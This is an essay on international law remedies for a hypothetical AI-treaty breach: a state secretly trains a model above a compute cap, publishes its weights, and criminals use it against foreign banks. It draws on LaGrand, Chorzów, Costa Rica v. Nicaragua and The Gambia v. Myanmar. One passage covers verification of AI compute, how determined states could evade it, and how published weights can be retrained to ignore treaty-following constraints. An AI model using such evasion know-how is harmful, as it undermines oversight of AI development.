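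The International Court of Justice has been cautious about ordering guarantees against repetition. Its leading case concerned Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers whom Arizona executed in 1999. American authorities had breached a treaty by not promptly telling them of their right to contact their consulate. Germany asked for a general assurance that the United States wouldn't repeat the breach, a commitment to make the right effective in American law and practice, and effective review of convictions in future death penalty cases where officials had violated the right.

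The International Court of Justice (2001) decided that the United States was already doing enough to meet Germany's first request. The United States had distributed over 60,000 brochures and 400,000 pocket cards to officials, was running training programmes, and had set up a permanent office. The Court treated the United States' repeated references to this work as a commitment to carry it through. It accepted that the programme couldn't rule out another failure, but noted that "no State could give such a guarantee". The Court granted Germany's other requests only in a more limited form. If the United States failed again and a German received a severe sentence, it would have to allow review of the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing.

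Three years later, Mexico sought more than the *LaGrand* commitment in the *Avena* case, which concerned 52 Mexicans sentenced to death in the United States. It argued that the American programme had failed, and said it had identified at least a hundred new cases in the first half of 2003. But the International Court of Justice (2004) found no evidence properly before it of a general pattern and held that the *LaGrand* commitment met Mexico's request too. The court also rejected Mexico's request for cessation because Mexico had not shown that the violation was continuing for the 52.

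The International Court of Justice declined to order guarantees against repetition in *Case concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Uruguay had breached its duties to cooperate with Argentina while planning two mills on their shared river, but not its duties to protect the environment. Argentina wanted "adequate guarantees" that Uruguay would respect the consultation procedure in future. The Court saw no special circumstances that called for them, since it presumes that a state will act in good faith once a court has declared its conduct wrongful. It held that the finding of breach was enough satisfaction for Argentina. Gilas notes that only one judge opposed this result.

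These cases give State B reason for modest expectations, but its case is stronger. The American failures in *LaGrand* were lapses by officials whom the government said it was trying to train. State A's ministry deliberately ordered what the treaty forbids, without letting inspectors see it. These circumstances should displace the presumption of good faith if any do. The variant, in which officials merely ignored two warnings, looks much more like *LaGrand*, and a court might accept better procedures at the ministry as enough.

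### What State A could offer

A promise from the ministry that ordered the run isn't worth much, so States B and C will want something they can check. The simplest guarantee would be regular inspections of Helix's datacenters, perhaps with monitoring of its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work, which occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Chips could have security features that log what they do. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three methods, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

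Baker and colleagues expect that states determined to cheat will be able to get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, so State A could offer them almost at once. But Helix's employees would be reporting on their own government, and how well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Inspectors would also need a way to detect datacenters that State A hasn't declared, because even close monitoring of Helix's known chips wouldn't detect the next run if it took place somewhere else.

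State A would also object that foreign inspectors might steal Helix's secrets. To address that risk, Baker and colleagues propose methods for confirming what a developer has done without revealing its models, data or code.

A more speculative guarantee would rely on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building agents that obey their users unless an instruction would violate a designated treaty. If State A used such agents to plan and run its training, they would refuse to start a run above the cap. States could then make partly self-enforcing commitments, if the technical and legal problems can be solved.

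For State A, this could at best supplement inspections. The article covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private developers. The ministry could also give the job to people or an agent without the restriction, so States B and C would still have to check which systems Helix was using. Nor would this help with the weights already in circulation, since anyone who has them can retrain the model to ignore a treaty.

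### Could a court order it?

A court with jurisdiction over the dispute can consider these remedies. In *LaGrand*, the United States argued that the Court had no power to require assurances, and the Court answered that jurisdiction over a breach includes jurisdiction over the remedies for it. But it didn't explain the legal basis for assurances, and it left the choice of means to the United States. An order to fit particular sensors in Helix's datacenters would go well beyond anything in *LaGrand*, *Avena* or *Pulp Mills*. It would also put international judges in charge of technical details inside a country, which many governments would resist.

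The *Trail Smelter* case is an older precedent for a detailed order. Fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the United States, and an arbitral tribunal ordered measures at the smelter to prevent further damage. A tribunal could regulate Helix in much the same way. But Canada and the United States had agreed beforehand to ask the tribunal what measures the smelter should adopt, and State A is unlikely to agree to that after a breach.

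Without such an agreement, State B's best chance may be to get State A to volunteer the details. In *LaGrand*, the Court held the United States to a programme that its lawyers had repeatedly cited. If State A tells the judges that it now inspects Helix every month and meters its power use, State B should ask for dates, numbers and access to the results, because the Court can hold State A only to what State A has described.

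## Reparation for the damage

Even if State A takes down Helix's download page and opens its datacenters to inspectors, State B's banks will still have lost $400 million. Article 31 of the ILC Articles requires a responsible state to make "full reparation for the injury caused by the internationally wrongful act". Injury covers material damage, meaning loss measurable in money, and moral damage, such as personal suffering or an affront to a state's dignity.

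The standard of full reparation comes from a dispute over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, which Poland took over in 1922 in breach of a convention with Germany. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled in 1928 that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and restore the situation that would probably have existed without it. Both governments agreed that Poland could no longer restore the factory, so Poland owed the factory's value, plus any loss that the value didn't cover.

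Courts still use the Chorzów test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the state had complied with the treaty. Most of the difficulty in the Helix case is in working out what would have happened.

### Restitution

Restitution comes first among the forms of reparation. Article 35 requires the responsible state to re-establish the situation that existed before the wrongful act, except to the extent that this is materially impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. For example, a state that seized ten paintings and burned four must return the other six and pay for the four.

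State A can't recall the copies of the weights that strangers hold, though it can ask hosting sites to remove them. It also can't return money that criminals took, unless its police find some of it in State A.

State A could also argue for keeping Helix's own copy. Since the treaty allows inspected runs above the cap, State A could describe its breach as skipping an inspection. Restitution shouldn't leave the other states better off than if State A had followed the procedure. In *LaGrand*, the remedy for any future failure to notify was a review of the conviction, not its cancellation. By the same logic, State A might owe a late inspection of the model rather than its destruction.

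State B may not care much either way, because an injured state can usually choose money over restitution.

### Compensation

Article 36 requires a responsible state to pay for any damage that restitution has not made good. The payment covers "any financially assessable damage including loss of profits insofar as it is established". A state can claim for its nationals' losses as well as its own, so State B can claim what the banks lost and what it spent itself, for example on outside experts to stop the attacks. If a bank had to suspend online lending for two weeks, State B could also claim the lost profit, provided the bank's records show what it would have earned.

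State A pays only for the loss. Some national courts award punitive damages for especially bad conduct, but international law does not allow them between states. Paparinskis (2024), in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, treats this as a point for the International Law Commission to confirm. A ministry that knowingly ordered an illegal publication therefore owes no more than one that misread the treaty. Article 36 also bases compensation on the victim's loss, not the wrongdoer's gain. If Helix earned $2 billion by selling access to the model, State A would still owe State B at most $250 million on the figures in the worked case. This is a weakness for a rule on AI, because a forbidden model could easily be worth more than the provable damage.

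State C's claim is harder to make. Its AI industry has grown more slowly because it kept to the cap, but the breach didn't cause that loss, since State C would have kept to the cap even if State A had too. State C would do better to claim for sales that its developers lost to Helix's illegal model, though it would have to show which customers switched and what they would have paid. A claim for damage to its economy as a whole would be more speculative. Paparinskis notes that the International Court of Justice left open in *DRC v. Uganda* whether such damage is compensable.

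### Putting a price on a wetland

Courts have had to value damage that is much harder to measure than stolen money. The best example is *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*. In 2010 Nicaragua sent people into a few hectares of wetland that both countries claimed, near the mouth of the San Juan River. They dug channels and felled close to 300 trees. The International Court of Justice found in 2015 that the land was Costa Rica's, and in 2018 it awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time.

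Costa Rica asked for about $2.9 million for environmental damage alone. Its experts priced everything the wetland did for people, including supplying timber, cleaning the air and sheltering wildlife, and counted the losses over fifty years. Nicaragua's experts estimated the cost of paying someone to protect a similar area until this one recovered, which came to around $30,000. The Court adopted neither method in full. It considered the wetland as a whole, started from Nicaragua's corrected version of the Costa Rican figures, and settled on $120,000.

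The rest of the award was much more exact:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | $120,000.00 |
| Restoring the wetland | $2,708.39 |
| Costa Rica's expenses, such as monitoring flights | $236,032.16 |
| Interest on those expenses | $20,150.04 |
| **Total** | **$378,890.59** |

The Court held that weak evidence about the amount of damage doesn't always defeat a claim, and that it can award an approximate sum if the figure is a reasonable inference from the facts. Costa Rica still had to prove that there was damage and that Nicaragua had caused it. Costa Rica also failed to recover the ordinary salaries of officials it would have paid anyway, so State B should not claim the ordinary salaries of its regular police.

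For State B, the case is most useful for losses that no invoice can prove, such as customers' leaked personal data or the time they spent without access to their accounts. A court would probably award something for these, but Costa Rica got only roughly 4 percent of what it claimed for environmental damage, so State B shouldn't expect judges to be generous with a novel method of valuation.

### Satisfaction

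Some injuries cannot be valued in money, even in principle. For example, a state whose treaty partner deceives it is wronged even if it loses no money. For injuries that neither restitution nor compensation can repair, Article 37 provides for satisfaction, which may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret, a formal apology or another suitable form. Satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the responsible state.

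The *Corfu Channel* case involved both compensation and satisfaction. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The Royal Navy then swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for failing to warn the ships. It also held that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty. The sweep caused Albania no financial loss. The Court decided that its own declaration of the violation was sufficient satisfaction.

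State C is in Albania's position. If it is entitled to bring a claim, it can expect a declaration or an apology and probably no money. It might benefit more in practice from asking State A to investigate how the order came about, discipline the officials responsible and publish what the model can do. Banks everywhere could use that information to defend themselves.

### Interest, careless banks and a second state

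Cases take years, and under Article 38 interest is payable where full reparation requires it. Interest runs from the date the state should have paid until the date it pays. On $250 million at 5 percent for ten years, simple interest comes to $125 million, and compound interest, where each year's interest also earns interest, comes to about $157 million.

In its 2001 commentary, the Commission was sceptical of compound interest, and practice since then has been mixed. Paparinskis reports that tribunals have awarded it in law of the sea disputes and increasingly in claims by investors, but that the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has rejected it. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, wants it to consider what should happen when interest outgrows the original debt. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026), he cites a case in which Costa Rica expropriated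 property worth $4.15 million and an arbitral tribunal awarded about $16 million some 22 years later, most of it interest.

Article 39 may reduce the compensation State A owes, because it takes into account wilful or negligent conduct that contributed to the injury, whether by the injured state or by anyone for whom that state is claiming. State B is claiming for its banks, so their carelessness counts against it. If a bank had known for months about the flaw that the criminals used and hadn't fixed it, State A needn't pay for the part of the loss caused by that failure. Under a related principle, even an innocent victim has to act sensibly once the damage begins. If a bank left its payment system running for a week after the first theft, State B probably couldn't recover that week's losses.

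If an agency of State D had run the programme jointly with State A's ministry, State B could hold each state responsible for the same wrongful act under Article 47, though it couldn't collect more in total than it had lost. The two states could then argue between themselves about how much each should pay. Nauru relied on this kind of rule when it sued Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered together with Britain and New Zealand. The International Court of Justice let the case proceed in 1992. If State D had only rented out chips without knowing what Helix was doing with them, Article 47 wouldn't apply, because State D would have committed no wrongful act.

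### Did State A cause the robberies?

State A will concede most of this but point out that Helix didn't rob anyone. Under Article 31, State A owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused.

Lawyers divide causation into two questions, which Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, describes in an article on AI and cyber operations. The first, factual causation, is whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the conduct. The second, legal causation, is whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible. Without the second requirement, a state could owe money for events that followed from its breach only through a long series of accidents.

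The International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. Other tribunals prefer "proximate cause" or "foreseeability". According to Oyarzábal, the commission that handled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found that in many cases the choice of words makes no difference to the result. He also notes that in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court accepted that the standard may vary with the rule broken and the nature of the damage.

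State A can contest even factual causation by arguing that the breach made no difference. If Helix had called in the inspectors, it could have published the same weights without breaching the treaty, and the same criminals could have used them to rob the same banks. State B would answer that the wrongful act was publishing an uninspected model, and that without this act there would have been no weights to download. It could add that inspectors might have noticed that the model could break into banks and warned somebody. A court would probably side with State B, if only because State A chose to avoid the inspection and should not benefit from uncertainty about its outcome. But State A's argument has some merit, and negotiators could remove it by banning publication of any model that fails a safety test.

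The harder dispute is over legal causation. State A can say that the criminals were adults who made their own decisions. They had no connection with the ministry, which did not want State B's banks robbed. The weights are a general tool, and most of the people who downloaded them presumably did nothing wrong. Robbing a bank also took planning, targets and a way to launder the money, none of which came from Helix. If a state has to pay for whatever strangers do with something it published, its liability has no clear limit.

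Tribunals limit the losses for which a state must pay compensation. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed compensation from Britain for letting Confederate warships such as the *Alabama* leave British ports. The arbitrators awarded $15.5 million in 1872, but had already ruled out claims for higher insurance premiums, the transfer of American shipping to the British flag and the prolonging of the war.

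State B replies that someone else's later misconduct doesn't by itself break the chain of causation. The Court held Albania liable for the whole of Britain's claim over the mines in the Corfu Channel, without finding that Albania had laid them. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court held Iran responsible for the hostages' detention from the moment it failed to protect the embassy. The International Law Commission thinks the case for making a state pay in full is even stronger when the other cause is a private person, because the victim may have no other government to sue.

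The *Naulilaa* arbitration of 1928 is closer to the Helix case. German troops attacked Portuguese forts in southern Angola in 1914, the Portuguese withdrew, and local people rose up and looted. The arbitrators held that Germany should have foreseen the uprising and was liable for part of the loss. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the UN body that handled the claims likewise accepted losses from the breakdown of civil order as direct losses, including many from ordinary looting. But a Security Council resolution had already declared Iraq liable, so a court might not follow that body's approach in a case about software.

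Marques's argument also partly supports State B. He argues that a state which deploys an AI system for cyber operations can't easily call an attack on the system's known weaknesses an unforeseeable intervention, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. But he is writing about a state using its own system, and Helix gave its model away. State A can argue that it had no control over what happened next, to which State B can reply that this lack of control is what made publishing the model dangerous.

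State B has the stronger argument, mainly because of the purpose of the ban on publication. Courts may consider whether the harm falls within the purpose of the rule that the state broke. A ban on publishing weights makes little sense unless the negotiators were worried about what strangers would do with them. If they foresaw criminal misuse, it would be odd for a court to hold that it was too remote. State A's best answer is that the negotiators were thinking of weapons or human extinction, and that bank robbery is an unlucky side effect.

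The argument would be weaker if State A had broken only the ban on training. If Helix had kept the weights private and thieves had stolen them, State B would have to show that the ban was also meant to protect other countries from theft of the model. The theft would also add another crime to the causal chain between the breach and the damage.

### From $400 million to $250 million

If the criminals' acts don't break the chain of causation, State B can claim $250 million of the banks' losses. The Chorzów test excludes the other $150 million because the banks would have lost that much to older tools anyway.

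In a real case these numbers would be less certain, and it would matter who had to prove them. Normally the claimant does. But in 1898 the crew of an American naval supply ship and local insurgents both looted British-owned property in the Philippines, and nobody could tell who had taken what. In the *Zafiro* case, decided in 1925, the tribunal still held the United States liable for the whole loss, though it refused interest because of the uncertainty. State B could use the case to argue that State A should pay all $400 million if the losses can't be separated.

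State A has an equally good argument in the other direction. Suppose another developer had legally published an equally capable model a few months after Helix did. The criminals would then have had what they needed anyway, so Helix's breach would have caused only the losses up to that date. If 40 percent of the extra loss had occurred by then, State A would owe $100 million. In a fast-moving field, this could be the most valuable point in State A's defence. It also creates a bad incentive for governments to hope that someone else publishes soon.

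| What the court finds | State A owes |
|---|---|
| The criminals' acts break the chain | Nothing |
| The chain holds, and $150 million was inevitable | $250 million |
| The chain holds, but nobody can separate the inevitable losses | Up to $400 million |
| The chain holds, $150 million was inevitable, and the banks' negligence caused $50 million of the rest | $200 million |
| The chain holds, $150 million was inevitable, and an equally capable legal model arrived after 40 percent of the extra loss | $100 million |

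These figures are for a state that ordered the publication. Compensation is harder to determine when a state merely failed to prevent the harm, because it also depends on what proper care would have achieved.

### The Commission returns to compensation

The 2001 text gives little guidance on how to calculate these sums, partly because its drafters had little precedent to draw on. The International Court of Justice awarded compensation only once in the twentieth century, in *Corfu Channel*, and barely explained how it reached the figure. Paparinskis counts three more awards by the Court since then and many by other tribunals. In 2024 he proposed that the Commission use them to fill in the detail of Article 36. The questions he lists include causation, lost profits, interest, and whether a court should reduce an award that the responsible state can't afford.

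The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025 and appointed him special rapporteur. He presented his first report in March 2026, and the members debated it in July. In June the Commission's online guide to the project, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, still listed the outcome as work in progress. Projects like this usually take years.

The main disagreement so far, which bears directly on AI, is whether the rules on compensation should depend on the obligation a state has broken. The 2024 proposal assumes that the rules are the same for every obligation. Oyarzábal told the Commission in July that he wants them to take account of the obligation, because he doubts one set of rules can be useful for investments, human rights and the environment at once. He also openly disagreed with Paparinskis on causation, which he doesn't think can be separated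 from the primary rules. He suggested that the Commission explain how directness, foreseeability and the purpose of the rule fit together, instead of picking one label.

State B would benefit if Oyarzábal's view prevailed. Under a general test of directness, State A could readily argue that the criminals acted independently. A test that starts from the ban on publication makes their crimes look like the expected result. But it would also make compensation less predictable, because the question would arise again with each new AI treaty.

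Oyarzábal also supports Paparinskis's proposed safeguard against crippling compensation. The safeguard would hardly matter for compensation of $250 million if State A is rich enough to train frontier models, but it could matter a great deal if criminals used the weights to shut down power grids on several continents. No existing article caps compensation in a case like that, though some of the losses may be excluded as too remote.

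### When there are too many victims for a court

State B's claim involves a manageable number of banks. If criminals had used the weights to empty the accounts of a million households in thirty countries, no court could hear the claims one at a time. States have sometimes set up claims commissions for this kind of problem, most recently for Ukraine.

The Ukrainian scheme has three parts. The first is a Register of Damage in The Hague, which the Council of Europe created in 2023 to collect claims and evidence. *International Claims Commissions as Reparations* (Giorgetti, 2025) reports that the register had more than 25,000 claims. *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that it had 210,000 by November 2026, in 44 categories from torture to property damage.

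The second part is a commission to decide the claims. States opened a convention for it in December 2025, and the text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026). The commission will be an administrative body that takes Russia's responsibility as given, so a family whose flat was destroyed has to show only that Russia's wrongful acts caused the damage and how much the damage was worth. Individuals, companies and the Ukrainian state can all claim, and the commission's decisions are final.

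The third part is a fund to pay the awards, which so far the convention mentions only as a possibility. The commission doesn't exist yet either. It needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start work, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ireland Joins First 5 Nations to Ratify Ukraine Claims Commission* (2026). On 1 October it had ten ratifications, and about ten more countries planned to ratify soon, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). In September, Naiduk's *War compensations for Ukrainians* (2026) reported that victims had received no compensation after more than four years of war.

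Older commissions show that the method can work. The UN Compensation Commission received over 2.7 million claims arising from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and awarded more than $52 billion to over 1.5 million claimants. Giorgetti, vice-chair of the Ukrainian register's board, explains that such bodies handle large numbers of claims by grouping similar ones, checking a statistical sample, and paying individuals modest lump sums before turning to companies and governments. A household that lost its savings to Helix's model could get a standard payment within a reasonable time, without hiring a machine learning expert.

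A claims commission also needs a source of funds. Iraq's oil sales paid for the Kuwaiti claims, and frozen Iranian assets paid for many American claims against Iran. Nobody arranged funding for the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission. It awarded about $161 million to Eritrea and $174 million to Ethiopia, and according to Giorgetti neither award has been paid. A commission for AI damage would need an arrangement like the Iraqi one, with a share of Helix's revenue as the obvious source. State A would have to agree to this, or the Security Council would have to impose it.

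### Evidence that would settle the matter

No international court appears to have decided whether a state must pay for crimes that strangers commit with AI software it released. A single judgment would clarify the law more than analogies to cases about minefields and embassies. The outcome would depend on the evidence, some of which is much easier to collect before the attacks than after.

State B first has to prove that the criminals used this model. If they had rented it from Helix, the company would have records of what they typed. Because they downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own machines, any records may exist only there. Police would need to seize some of those machines, or find traces in the attack code that only Helix's model tends to leave.

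To separate the $150 million from the $250 million, State B could compare thefts before and after publication, and compare banks that the model could break into with similar banks that it couldn't. Researchers could also give some people with ordinary hacking skills the older tools and others the Helix model, then have both groups attack copies of a bank's systems. If the second group did no better, State B's claim would be much weaker. Repeating the experiment with other published models would show how soon the criminals could have managed without Helix.

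Foreseeability depends on what State A knew. If Helix tested the model before release, found that it could break into banks and told the ministry, State A could hardly claim that the robberies were unforeseeable. If competent tests found nothing, State A would have a much stronger case. States B and C should therefore ask for the test results while Helix still has them.

The last piece of evidence is the treaty's negotiating record. If the delegates discussed criminals using published weights, even in a single paragraph, State B would probably win the argument about remoteness. If the record mentions only bioweapons, State A will cite it to argue that the damage was too remote.

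## Who may demand compliance

State A owes cessation and reparation from the day of the breach, but little will happen until another state demands them. The ILC Articles call such a formal demand "invoking" responsibility. The International Law Commission explains that a state does this by making a specific claim, for example for compensation, or by starting a case. Criticism alone does not invoke responsibility, and any government may protest about Helix without showing that the treaty gives it a right to do so.

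To go further, a state must either be injured under Article 42 or fall within Article 48, which gives a more limited claim to states that share a common interest. State B is injured on almost any view. State C lost nothing in the attacks, so its position depends on what kind of promise the compute cap is.

### Injured states

Under Article 42, a state can be injured in three ways:

- The responsible state owed the duty to it individually.
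- The responsible state owed the duty to a group of states, or to all states, and the breach specially affects this one.
- The responsible state owed the duty to a group or to all states, and the breach radically changes the position of all the others as regards their own further performance.

A government's duty to protect a foreign embassy is an individual one, owed to the state whose embassy it is, even though nearly every state is a party to the treaty that imposes the duty. By contrast, State A owes compliance with the compute cap to every party. If the treaty had also given State B a right to send its own inspectors to Helix, and State A had turned them away, State A would have breached a duty owed to State B individually.

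State B can demand compliance as a specially affected state. The Commission's example is pollution of the high seas, which concerns every party to the law of the sea convention but particularly harms the states whose beaches and fisheries it reaches. No minimum amount of damage is required, but the breach must affect the state in a way that distinguishes it from the other parties. An extra $250 million in thefts from State B's banks does that.

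However, the thefts resulted from the publication of the weights. If Helix had trained the model and kept it private, State B would have lost nothing and would be in the same position as State C. There may therefore be no specially affected state while an illegal training run is still going on, which is when a demand to stop would do the most good. Whether any state is injured at that stage depends on the last part of Article 42.

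### Is a training cap like a disarmament treaty?

The last part of Article 42 covers interdependent obligations, which each party performs only because the others do. The Commission's main example is a disarmament treaty. If one party secretly rebuilds its missiles, the others are in danger because they kept their word. They are all injured, even if none can prove damage. The Antarctic Treaty is another example. If a party claimed sovereignty over an unclaimed part of Antarctica, every other party could demand that it annul the claim.

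State C will say that a training cap works the same way. State C slowed its own AI industry on the understanding that State A would do the same. A government that stays under the cap while a rival exceeds it may fall behind in a technology with military uses, and it can't easily make up the lost time.

State A has two reasonable answers. One is that the cap is a safety rule. State C's compliance has value whatever State A does, because State C's own citizens are safer from uninspected models if it doesn't train them. The Commission prefers the word "interdependent" partly because an older term, "integral", had led people to include human rights and environmental duties, which states don't owe on an all-or-nothing basis. The other answer is that the treaty allows large runs after an inspection, so State C gave up only uninspected models, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up missiles.

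The parties' reasons for agreeing to the cap therefore matter, and the treaty may contain evidence of them. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, which suggests that states didn't want to be bound while their rivals weren't. A similar clause in an AI treaty, or a right to withdraw if another party exceeds the cap, would help State C. A text concerned mainly with accident reports and consumer protection would help State A.

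State C must also show that this breach was serious enough. The Commission wanted the category to be narrow, and even under a disarmament treaty it doesn't treat every breach as an injury to every other party. A run that went 2 percent over the cap by mistake would hardly change State C's position radically. An order from a ministry to evade inspection is much worse, because the other parties can no longer trust State A's declarations. The publication of the weights did the most harm to State B, but it may weaken State C's case, because State C can download the model and so has not fallen as far behind.

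The obligation to respect a strict cap between rival AI powers would probably be interdependent. The invented treaty is less clear because of its inspection procedure, and State C could well lose the argument. Negotiators could remove the doubt by stating in the treaty that any breach of the cap injures every party.

Drafters should consider the side effects before making every party an injured state, because the law of treaties uses almost the same test to decide when a party may suspend a treaty. After a material breach of an interdependent treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any other party suspend it towards everyone, including those that have complied. State C could then start uninspected training runs. A sensible clause would make every party an injured state but restrict the right to suspend the cap.

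### What a state that is not injured may claim

Even if State C isn't injured, it can complain under Article 48(1)(a) if State A owes the duty to a group that includes State C and the duty exists to protect a collective interest of the group. Lawyers call these duties obligations erga omnes partes, meaning owed to all the parties. The Commission's examples of collective interests include a region's environment or security, and a treaty meant to keep dangerous AI models under inspection would almost certainly qualify. State C can complain alone and without State B's permission.

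A state that is not injured can claim less than an injured state, and only what Article 48(2) lists. The table shows what each state could claim over the publication of the weights. If an illegal training run harmed nobody, State B would be in the same position as State C.

| Claim | State B | State C, if injured | State C, if not injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruling that State A broke the treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
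| An end to any continuing breach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantees of non-repetition, if circumstances require | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restitution | For itself | For itself | Only for State B or other beneficiaries |
| Compensation | $250 million for its banks, plus its own costs, if it proves causation | Only for its own proven losses, probably none | Only for State B or other beneficiaries |
| Apology or other satisfaction | For itself | For itself | Only for State B or other beneficiaries |

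The last two columns differ less than they appear to, because State C mostly wants State A to obey the cap and can demand that either way. The Commission thinks that if State C doesn't seek compensation for itself, a court may not need to decide which article applies, as long as one of them does. The distinction matters more if State C wants to retaliate, because it is disputed whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures.

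A 1923 case shows how several states can sue together over one breach without all seeking compensation. Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a steamer chartered by a French company, pass through the Kiel Canal. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued together under a clause in the Treaty of Versailles that let "any interested Power" do so. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration. France, whose company had borne the loss, received the compensation.

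State C's right to seek money for State B has a less secure basis. The Commission admitted that this part of Article 48 involved "progressive development", its term for going beyond the existing law. *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, by Bodansky and Crook, reports the scholar David Caron's warning that the articles look so much like a treaty that judges may apply them word for word without checking whether the Commission was right. This provision was an obvious candidate for such a check, and in November 2026 the International Court of Justice finally applied the idea.

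### From Barcelona Traction to the Rohingya

The Court once took a much stricter view. Ethiopia and Liberia had challenged South Africa's conduct in South West Africa, now Namibia, including apartheid. In 1966 the Court held, on the president's casting vote, that the two states had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter. The decision drew heavy criticism, and the Commission describes Article 48 as a deliberate departure from it.

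The Court changed direction four years later in *Barcelona Traction*, a case about a bankrupt electricity company. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders and lost, because the company was Canadian. But the judges remarked in passing that a state owes some obligations to the international community as a whole, and that all states have a legal interest in protecting the rights involved. They called these obligations *erga omnes* and gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples.

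The International Court of Justice first relied on a common interest to let a state sue in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of mass torture, was living in Senegal, which the Convention against Torture obliged to prosecute or extradite him. Belgium argued that it had a special interest because its own authorities wanted to try him. The Court did not need to decide this, because it held that all parties to the convention share an interest in compliance and any of them could sue. It ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

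The Gambia went further when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, who were not its nationals and lived thousands of miles away. Myanmar argued that only a specially affected state could sue, that a state can bring claims only for its own nationals, and that Bangladesh, which had received many of the refugees, should come first. The International Court of Justice (2022) rejected these arguments by fifteen votes to one. It held that any party to the Genocide Convention may invoke another party's responsibility without showing a special interest. It noted that the victims of genocide are often nationals of the state that commits it, so if a special interest were required, in many cases no state could sue. In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, Kress (2022) agreed that The Gambia needed no separate legal interest.

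That judgment let The Gambia seek a finding of breach and an end to the breach, but didn't settle whether it could claim reparation. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), Myanmar argued at the 2026 hearings that none of the remedies The Gambia wanted had any basis in law or fact. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) describes practice on such reparation claims as "scarce to non-existent", with one arguable exception in the Netherlands' claim against Russia over the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*.

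On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled for The Gambia, holding by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (Amos, 2026) reports that the Court ordered Myanmar to allow the refugees' safe return, punish those responsible and pay compensation, with the amount to be set later. EJIL: Talk! points out that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The reparation is for the victims, and The Gambia receives none of it.

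This is the best authority State C could hope for, and part of it should help State B too. In deciding whether to order guarantees, the Court considered the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the act and the risk of repetition. When it assessed that risk, it left out the presumption of good faith that had defeated Argentina's request in *Pulp Mills*. If a ministry deliberately evaded inspection, at least the last two factors would favor ordering guarantees. But the Court declined to order Myanmar to give every Rohingya citizenship, so State C shouldn't expect it to rewrite State A's AI policy.

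Deciding who speaks for the victims can also be difficult. Bajpai (2026) raises this problem in *Standing Is Not Representation* for the Rohingya, who now depend on The Gambia in the compensation phase. The Helix case is easier because State B has a government that can say what it wants. If State B preferred to drop its claim to secure a trade deal, State C could hardly insist on collecting $250 million on State B's behalf. State C could still ask for Helix's download page to be taken down, since that request protects every party.

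### Objections from the bench

Judge Xue Hanqin dissented in both the Habré case and the 2022 judgment. In 2012 she argued that the Court had confused an interest in seeing a treaty obeyed with a right to sue over it. She read the famous passage in *Barcelona Traction* as describing the substance of states' obligations, not as giving every state a right to sue. Her reading is fair, since the Court also observed in that judgment that human rights treaties of worldwide scope did not let states protect victims regardless of their nationality.

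Judge Leonid Skotnikov agreed with the 2012 outcome but not with this part of the reasoning. He pointed out that the Convention against Torture lets a state opt out of the Court's jurisdiction and makes another procedure for complaints between states optional. He argued that it would be strange for the parties to give each other a general right to enforce the treaty and then make enforcement so easy to avoid.

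The opt-outs can instead be explained as limits on whether a particular court may hear a claim. Article 48 determines whether a state has a claim to bring, and a state can have one even if no court may hear it. In 2022 the Court rejected Xue's distinction between the right to invoke responsibility and standing to sue, holding that it had "no basis in law", at least under the Genocide Convention.

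Myanmar also warned that disputes would multiply, and that outsiders might override the wishes of the state most affected. Cases have not multiplied so far, perhaps because suing a foreign government is expensive and makes enemies. The second concern is more serious for AI. State B might be negotiating quietly with State A for the names of the people who downloaded the weights. Article 48 does not require State C to wait for those talks to end before filing a case, and filing could cause them to collapse.

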